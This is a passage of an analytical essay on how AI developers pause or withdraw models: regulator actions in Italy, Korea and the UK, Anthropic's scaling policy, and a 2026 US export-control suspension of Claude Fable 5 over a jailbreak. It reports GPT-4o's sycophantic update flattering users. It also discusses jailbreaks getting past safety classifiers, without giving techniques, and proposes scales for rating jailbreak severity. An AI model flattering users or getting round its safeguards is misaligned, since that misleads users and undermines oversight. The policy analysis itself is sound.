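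DeepSeek fared worse in Italy, where the Garante blocked its service and the ban was still in force in March 2026. A Cross-Border Data Forum article attributes the ban to DeepSeek's failure to engage with the GDPR's requirements. A Korean official said he knew of no other country where the company had suspended its service voluntarily, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. The contrast suggests that cooperating got DeepSeek better terms in Seoul, though the two authorities work under different laws.

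### Pauses that no regulator ordered

Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to make images of people in February 2024 and admitted a fault almost at once. It had added the image-making feature three weeks earlier, and users found that it misrepresented the race of historical figures. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* (Morris, 2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke". In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the feature had "missed the mark" and that Google had "acknowledged the mistake". He explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when users asked for, say, football players.

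Google's condition for ending the pause was vague. The company would work on the accuracy of the images, and it alone would decide when they were accurate enough. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff "structural changes" and better launch processes in a memo that Michigan Public (2024) quotes. The feature began to return in late August, about six months after Google paused it, starting with paying users.

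OpenAI conceded more in April 2025. On the 25th it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI began rolling the update back three days later. "We fell short and are working on getting it right," it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that such behaviour can "raise safety concerns", including over mental health and emotional dependence. A lawyer for an injured user could quote either statement. OpenAI planned to change its training methods and let more users test updates, but it did not need to set an exit condition because it did not propose to bring the faulty version back.

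Google took a different approach in November 2025, when it removed its Gemma model from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models. Gemma had invented criminal allegations against Marsha Blackburn, a US senator, and she had accused Google of defamation. In a post that Android Central's *Google shelves Gemma AI after it spat out a bogus claim* reproduces, Google wrote that it had seen "reports of non-developers trying to use Gemma in AI Studio" to ask factual questions, and added, "We never intended this". This explanation has some merit, because users of AI Studio had to declare that they were developers. But a developer who asked the same question could have received the same false answer, and Google's explanation did not address why the model made it up.

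The removal was also limited. Developers could still use Gemma through its API, as Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025) noted, and its weights were still public. On 21 November, Blackburn wrote to Pichai again, complaining that Google had failed to respond meaningfully, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025).

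X restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026 while the British regulator Ofcom was investigating. People had been using Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children, and sharing them on X. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and a week later opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to protect people in the UK from illegal content. A defence of Grok, quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), blamed any unexpected results on "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts". By the next morning X had announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. It also said it would block users from generating such images wherever they were illegal, The Media Leader reported in *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*.

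X described its changes without calling anything a fault. The restrictions were incomplete at first. Taylor Wessing cites reports that users in Britain, France and Belgium could still make images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. Ofcom (2026) called the measures "a welcome development" but was still investigating on 3 February. X gave no sign that it meant to restore what it had blocked, so this was closer to a permanent restriction than to a pause.

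### When companies concede

| Case | Time paused | Who asked | What the company conceded | What changed before the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 28 days | Italian regulator, by order | Nothing; it maintained that it complied | Privacy notices, tools to object and correct, new legal basis, age gate |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | About 6 months | No regulator; public criticism | A "mistake" | Google promised more accurate images and better launch processes |
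| Meta's training on European posts, 2024–25 | About 11 months | Irish regulator, by request | Nothing; it was "highly confident" that it complied | Clearer notices, better ways to object, de-identified data, output filters |
| X's data for Grok, 2024 | 27 days, then permanent | Irish regulator, in court | No breach, but it gave up the data | No return |
| DeepSeek's app in South Korea, 2025 | About 10 weeks | Korean regulator, by recommendation | Attention to privacy law "somewhat lacking" | The regulator sought changes to meet Korean privacy law |
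| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Withdrawn after 3 days | No regulator; OpenAI acted itself | "We fell short" | Earlier version restored |
| Gemma in AI Studio, 2025 | Removed with no return date | A senator complained | No fault; the wrong people had used it | No return announced |
| Grok's image tools, 2026 | Lasting restriction | British regulator had an inquiry open | No fault | No return planned |

Companies admitted faults most readily when no regulator or accuser could use the admission against them. Google and OpenAI admitted faults in Gemini and GPT-4o after public complaints, and no regulator's inquiry had prompted either pause. When regulators were inquiring, OpenAI and Meta insisted that they complied with the law, and X promised to change its conduct without admitting a breach.

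Whether the company acted on its own initiative seems to matter less than legal exposure. Nobody ordered Google to remove Gemma or X to restrict Grok, yet neither company admitted a fault, and in both cases someone was already alleging a legal wrong. How obvious the fault was cannot fully explain the difference either, since Grok's images were on public display. Google offers the most telling comparison, because it conceded a mistake over Gemini but not over Gemma 20 months later. DeepSeek is the exception, as it made its concession to the regulator investigating it. Legal exposure plausibly explains the pattern, but eight cases are too few to establish that.

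How much a company changed had little to do with whether it admitted fault. OpenAI made seven specific changes in Italy while denying that it had broken the law, and Meta rebuilt much of its plan. Google admitted its mistake with Gemini but promised only general improvements. A regulator that mainly wants a better service may therefore have little reason to insist on an admission, and could get less cooperation if it did.

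Most of these reviews concerned privacy or offensive, false or illegal content. The GPT-4o update came closest to raising a question about the model's own safety, though the worry was its effect on vulnerable users. None of the eight cases concerned dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computer systems. The Garante could check for a privacy notice by looking at a website. It would have needed far more evidence to show that a model lacked a dangerous skill, as the 300 failed attempts against Marlow illustrate, so OpenAI's four weeks in Italy are little guide to how long such a review would take.

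## 2019 to spring 2026: promises to pause and the first models held back

Developers worried about dangerous capabilities well before regulators took an interest in ChatGPT. OpenAI held back a language model because of this worry in 2019, and starting in 2023 the leading companies wrote down the conditions under which they would do the same.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could write whole paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI withheld the trained model, citing "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The company released a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

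Critics suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, questioned whether "all the fanfare was warranted", according to MIT Technology Review. Jack Clark of OpenAI answered that the field needed precedents. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* also defended the decision. It argued that although Photoshop had long made fake media possible, fakes had never been so easy to produce, and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth.

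In May OpenAI replaced its refusal to publish the full model with a "staged release", publishing successively larger versions with time between them to study the effects. The February version had 124 million parameters (weights), or 8% of the full model's 1,558 million. A version about a quarter of the full size followed, and in August one with 774 million, about half. Selected research institutions studied the full model in the meantime. In August OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the half-size version changed its mind. By then it intended to release the model unless it was shown to be unsafe, whereas in February OpenAI's concerns alone had been enough to hold it back.

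OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it couldn't know of every threat and that determined people could build a similar model themselves. It also found that text from larger models was harder to detect.

These findings don't settle whether OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Nine months without visible misuse would be expected whether GPT-2 was harmless or the staged release had worked. Most of the evidence about actual misuse also came from smaller versions of the model. OpenAI had never claimed to have found GPT-2 dangerous, so it could release the model without retracting anything.

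### Anthropic's promise of September 2023

OpenAI improvised its plan for releasing GPT-2. Anthropic (2023) instead set out its conditions in advance in a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which drew on work by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (later METR). The company promised to pause scaling its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

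The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its then-current models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it passed half of a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Each higher level required stronger protection against theft of the weights and against misuse.

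Anthropic meant its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous. It would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training computation that also counts improvements in technique, and at least every three months. It aimed to have the tests trigger at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. Suppose that the tests would trigger at 100 units and the danger would begin at 600. A model that just passed at 99 units would face its next test at 396, which leaves some room to stop before 600. (Anthropic admitted that it was hard to put a firm upper limit on what a model could do, so the true margin might be smaller.)

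If a test triggered and the safeguards for the next level weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training and analyse the risk. What happened next depended on the result:

- If the test had been too cautious and the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic had to write new tests and update the policy before it resumed.
- If the model was close to the next level, training had to wait until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
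- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic had to lock down the weights at once and convene senior staff, including the chief executive, to consider deleting them.

By pausing under this policy, Anthropic would therefore concede only that a warning test had triggered. It could stop, investigate and truthfully announce that the model had never been dangerous. The conditions for ending a pause were also unusually specific for a company's own policy. Anthropic did not say who would judge whether a test had been too cautious, but its board had to approve any update to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public mission. A Responsible Scaling Officer reported to the board and the Trust every quarter. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and to keep existing models available to its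 partners during one.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each danger threshold. It then had to strengthen its safeguards whenever it could no longer rule out a danger, even if it hadn't found one. It did so in May 2025 by activating ASL-3 safeguards for a model without having established that the model needed them. Because those safeguards were ready, it did not have to pause.

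### Seoul, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to set its own thresholds beyond which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The companies were to consult outsiders where appropriate, but each would judge for itself whether it had crossed its thresholds. A company that held back a model on these grounds would concede far more than Anthropic would after a warning test, because it would be admitting that it couldn't reduce the risk to a level it had itself called tolerable.

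OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models from low to critical in four areas, including cybersecurity, both before and after safeguards. OpenAI would not release a model that still scored "high" with its safeguards in place, and would stop developing one that still scored "critical". A group of staff advised the leadership, which made the decisions, and the board could overrule them. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two levels: High, which required adequate safeguards before release, and Critical, which required them during development as well. OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

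A score of High or Critical describes a model's capability. If OpenAI pauses a model because of such a score, it concedes that the model has the capability, but not that the model would be dangerous with safeguards in place. OpenAI could also act before settling on a score, as its "cannot rule out" statement of August 2026 shows.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm, and planned early-warning tests that a model would trigger before reaching them. If a model triggered the tests before safeguards were ready, the company would pause further development or release, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. This promise was much weaker than Anthropic's because the company could respond to a warning by testing again. Google's own governance bodies would decide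 whether to pause, and by pausing, the company would have conceded little more than that the model might be approaching a critical level.

### Version 3.0 drops the promise

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which no longer commits the company to pause whenever it lacks adequate safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and most of the more demanding safeguards are now recommendations.

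The main reason given in the policy is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while its rivals continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive as telling TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) also complained of an anti-regulatory political climate and said it might be impossible to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged the strongest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible".

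Another reason was that the evidence was unclear. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high, and a laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results. Such trials took so long that more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It is the same middle ground as Marlow's after 300 failed attacks, except that further testing had not resolved the uncertainty. Anthropic had taken precautions in such cases, but found that its own uncertainty was a weak argument for persuading other companies or governments to act.

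Anthropic retained two promises to delay, both limited to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. The first applies if Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are as good. Neither condition is likely to hold often. Amodei estimates that US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead is improbable, and a company seldom knows enough about all its rivals' safeguards to satisfy the second condition.

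Ordinarily, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to proceed. The board and the Trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk its rivals already create.

Critics mainly complained that people had relied on the promise. In *The end of voluntary pauses*, Hashim rejected the claim that Anthropic could not keep such a commitment alone, and thought "will not" more accurate. He argued that voluntary pauses were supposed to build political support for rules that would bind everyone, and that the developer apparently most committed to safety had now admitted that even it couldn't be trusted to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz described a view common among close observers, that Anthropic had broken its commitments and that other laboratories' promises were now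 worth little too. Engadget noted in *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* that the change came on the same day as reports that the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted access to Claude.

The old promise had been less firm than many people thought. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause back to the first version, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The second version extended the clause to any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, but they fault it for letting people believe the promise was binding. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that no published report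 could have the same effect.

They ended up more favourable to the change than they began, partly because the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold. Doing so might have forced it to pause or pay for very costly safeguards. Rule 407 addresses a similar disincentive to making repairs. Version 3.0 makes it easier to admit a danger by removing the automatic duty to act on it. In regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must acknowledge when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, even if it decides to carry on. It could therefore concede that a model is dangerous without pausing it, the reverse of pausing without conceding danger. This allows more candour if Anthropic uses it, but the company still writes the reports and chooses what to leave out, and it must bring in an outside reviewer only in narrow circumstances.

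Although Anthropic had given up the promise, version 3.1 of its policy, which took effect on 2 April, made explicit that the company remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even if the policy didn't require it. The RL freeze that Perez records came in the same month.

### The hold on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic also held back a finished model that spring. Claude Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic openly treated the capability as dangerous, but it also cited the cost of serving the model, an ordinary commercial reason to limit access.

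The danger thresholds in version 3.0 did not require the hold. They cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not hacking. Williams and Freund noted in March that the policy no longer mentioned cyber operations, and suggested that Anthropic might no longer expect such operations to cause catastrophic harm. Within weeks, Anthropic gave hacking as the reason for its most conspicuous release hold. The case shows that a developer may hold back a model that its written policy would let it release, and that an outsider could not have predicted this hold from the policy.

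Anthropic had allowed for this form of hold in 2023, before the new policy. Under what it called "tiered access", a small group of vetted users could get a model whose useful and dangerous capabilities were inseparable. The public eventually got Claude Fable 5, which according to Fortune (2026) had the same underlying capabilities as Mythos but more guardrails and safety filters. This suggests that the lack of safeguards was a real obstacle to a public release, though it doesn't show how much the serving costs mattered.

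In 2019 OpenAI had only feared that people might misuse GPT-2, whereas Anthropic conceded that Mythos had a dangerous skill. This was easy to concede because a model that finds flaws other tools miss is valuable as well as dangerous. By admitting the danger, Anthropic also advertised the product, as critics had accused OpenAI of doing. It did not have to admit that a safeguard had failed or that a member of the public had come to harm. Admitting that a filter doesn't work in a product already on sale has no such promotional value.

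By holding Mythos back, Anthropic still gave up sales to everyone outside the chosen group. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Anthropic held Mythos back voluntarily, since the government's order did not come until June.

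## June 2026: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic took the model offline worldwide in response to a US government order. The company obeyed the order but disputed the reason for it, and never agreed that the model was unsafe. Customers lost access for two and a half weeks.

### From release to return

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of people working on its safeguards in the month before launch. The company also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A source close to the company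 told Axios that the government knew of the launch in advance and did not object.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic about it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026). At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

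The two sides disagree about how Friday 12 June began. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained "national security threat". At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

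Anthropic's senior technical staff flew to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

### What the order required and what Anthropic chose

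Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to apply for a licence before the models went "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (News Times, 2026, reproduced from Bloomberg), but he did not order the company to switch anything off. The export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. US citizens and lawful residents are not foreign persons under the rules, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, so Americans at home could lawfully have kept using both models.

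Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had little choice, since it had hundreds of millions of users and the letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The explanation fits Fable 5 better than Mythos 5, because Anthropic knew exactly which organisations had Mythos 5, but those organisations would still have had to sort their staff by citizenship. Lutnick removed this difficulty on 26 June by exempting the approved organisations' foreign employees as well.

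Officials had telephoned Anthropic that afternoon to ask for the worldwide shutdown. Anthropic declined, but within hours it did roughly what they had asked, under a legal order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened". A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business, in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company never refused to fix anything. Both may be right, because a company can be willing to fix a fault but unwilling to take its product offline in the meantime.

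Pausing voluntarily would have let Anthropic write its own notice and set the condition for ending the pause. But stopping a newly released model within 90 minutes, on a demand it considered unexplained, would have undercut its argument that a narrow jailbreak does not justify a withdrawal. Anthropic refused, which preserved that argument but left it without control over the pause.

The order also locked out Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. It restricted their internal use because of their citizenship, not because of what they did. They had no licensed access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, until Lutnick exempted them in his letter of 26 June, and the restriction on Fable 5 lasted four days longer. The legal case may have been strongest against some of these employees. The Harvard Law Review essay accepts that access to a model's weights is probably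 a release of technology, whereas a customer who types a prompt never sees the weights. But the jailbreak that alarmed the government was one that customers could carry out by typing prompts.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Officials gave several reasons for the order, each implying a different condition for lifting it. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X the next day that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the government wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the flaw.

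On Sacks's account, then, a patch would be enough. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Anthropic could do little about that. Gizmodo reported a third condition, guardrails that nobody could get around, which many security experts think impossible. On 18 June four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what his criteria were, who would decide that Anthropic had met them, and whether the department had first sought a voluntary pause (U.S. House of Representatives, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

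Earlier concerns may have contributed to the June order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of Mythos users, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company soon after the government asked. Semafor reported that suspicion of Chinese access was also a reason for the June order, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. If these concerns weighed heavily, the jailbreak triggered the order but was not the only reason for it, and a better classifier would have addressed only part of the problem.

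Jeffrey Kessler gave the fullest official account when he testified to a House committee in July. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Other agencies had not reviewed the order beforehand, and Kessler said the law did not require them to. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models.

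Anthropic first replied on the night of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company called the order "a misunderstanding" and wrote that it had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it gave a fuller account and added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

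By then, Anthropic had run the same tasks on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, all found the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos. Anthropic shared the report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. After reading it, she told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

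These tests are good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing an attacker couldn't get elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about what someone else might obtain with the same technique, and Anthropic chose and ran them. According to Fox Business, administration officials claimed that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. If that were true, it wouldn't matter that Haiku could reproduce one example, but officials did not publicly demonstrate this.

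CAISI could have settled much of this. Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Anthropic is the only source for this. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that, a few days before Fable 5's release, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. The reported verdict is awkward for the Commerce Department, since Kessler had named CAISI as the place where such assessments are made. It does not refute the order, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have an important gap.

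### The terms of return

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress" and that appropriate safeguards were in place. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in an annex, but kept the right to change the list "at any time". However, Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic had met the government's concerns.

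He addressed the letter of 30 June to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, instead of to Amodei, as Baran (2026) reported in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Lutnick announced on X that, after BIS had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the two models, "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to three things:

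- to detect and address security risks proactively;
- to work with the government on protocols for these and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

These conditions describe how Anthropic should behave from now on, so no test could show that it has met them. Frenkel and Swanson quoted Lutnick as saying that he "reserves the right to reevaluate the decisions made in this letter" if the company falls short or circumstances change. The law firm Spencer Fane called the result a ceasefire rather than a peace treaty.

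Anthropic's own list of commitments was longer. For models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it promised government testers early access to both the model and its safeguards, and help from its staff. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the new defences for testing. It offered computing power for government research and support for a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued work that was nearly two years old, so an outsider can't tell how much of it Anthropic promised in order to get Fable 5 back.

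The main technical change was a new safety classifier. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. That figure covers only this technique, not variations on it. Even for this technique, if the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Anthropic relies on monitoring to detect anyone who tries that many times.

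The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8 was among the models that found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit, so a blocked user may get much the same answer from the weaker model unless its safeguards refuse the request. This fallback makes sense if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said, but then the classifier inconvenienced programmers for little gain in security.

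Lutnick presented the outcome as Anthropic complying with the government. According to Fortune, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. When asked in early September whether he trusted Amodei, he said, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

### Is fixing a minor fault a concession?

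Training a new classifier was arguably not an admission that the model was unsafe. The committee note to Rule 407 observes that a repair is not in fact an admission, and Anthropic had reason to make this one whether or not the jailbreak was dangerous, because the government controlled access to its most important product. Anthropic also says its classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. According to the company, Amazon's technique only got requests within that margin past the classifiers. Anthropic could therefore restore the margin without agreeing that anyone had got past it to something dangerous.

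The opposite answer starts from Anthropic's claim at launch that strong safeguards made it safe to give the public Fable 5, when only vetted partners could have Mythos 5. Someone then got Fable 5 to do something those safeguards were meant to block, and Anthropic changed them in about two weeks, to the detriment of its paying users. Perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, as the company said on 12 June, but it was able to fix this one. The statement announcing the return contained "a lot of damage control", according to Android Authority's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale* (2026).

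Each answer is right about a different claim. Anthropic conceded that its classifiers had missed something they were set to catch, but not that what they missed was dangerous, and nobody can infer this from a repair made under such pressure. Amodei conceded about as much in November, when he measured misuse classifiers against the company's own standard. A court might treat the repair less generously than a voluntary one, because *O'Dell v. Hercules* makes an exception for ordered measures. Anthropic could answer that the government had ordered it to obtain a licence, and that nobody had ordered a classifier.

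### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Much of the dispute was over the word "minor". Sacks argued that a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor, while Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Neither could cite an agreed standard, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The draft of 30 June scores a jailbreak on four criteria. The first two measure what an attacker gains, and the other two measure how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm.

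| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if | Amazon's technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | It significantly speeds up even experts | Low, on Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or kinds of attack | Low, on Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try | Possibly high; Anthropic called it relatively simple |
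| Discoverability | It needs specialist knowledge | It is well known and available online | Possibly high; officials said six companies found a workaround |

The scores in the last column are estimates from public accounts, and Anthropic has not published its own. They may explain why the two sides disagreed about the same jailbreak. Anthropic was talking about the first two criteria, while an official who had just heard from six companies had reason to worry about the others.

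The draft gives no rule for combining the scores. Suppose each criterion runs from 1 to 5 and Amazon's technique scores 1, 1, 4 and 4. Adding the scores gives 10 out of 20, which looks moderately serious, while multiplying them gives 16 out of 625, which looks trivial. Multiplying seems more accurate, since an easy and well-known technique does little harm if it gives an attacker nothing new, but a government worried about how little it knows about a new model might prefer to add.

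The draft also does not state a score at which a model should go offline, so the scale could show that a suspension was disproportionate but not when one would be justified. Anthropic intends the scale to guide its own response, and promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks.

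*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a similar scale with a clearer place for suspension. Its four axes are universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Depth, the main addition, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a conversation, or a long task that a model carries out as an agent. The paper recommends stronger responses as the risk rises, from patching the jailbreak, to restricting access to users with verified identities, to cutting off public access.

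CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency, rather than developers, score jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. This seems better for settling disputes like the one in June, when the developer and the government each had reasons to score the same jailbreak differently. It would also have produced the comparison with weaker models before the order, instead of afterward, when Anthropic published it.

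### Lawyers, customers and allies

Lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the power to issue the order. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute about emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the statute in this way. The rule names particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology behind it, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

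The department's best argument is probably that a foreign laboratory could extract some of the technology without ever seeing the weights, through distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Anthropic has often warned of this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the export rules exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

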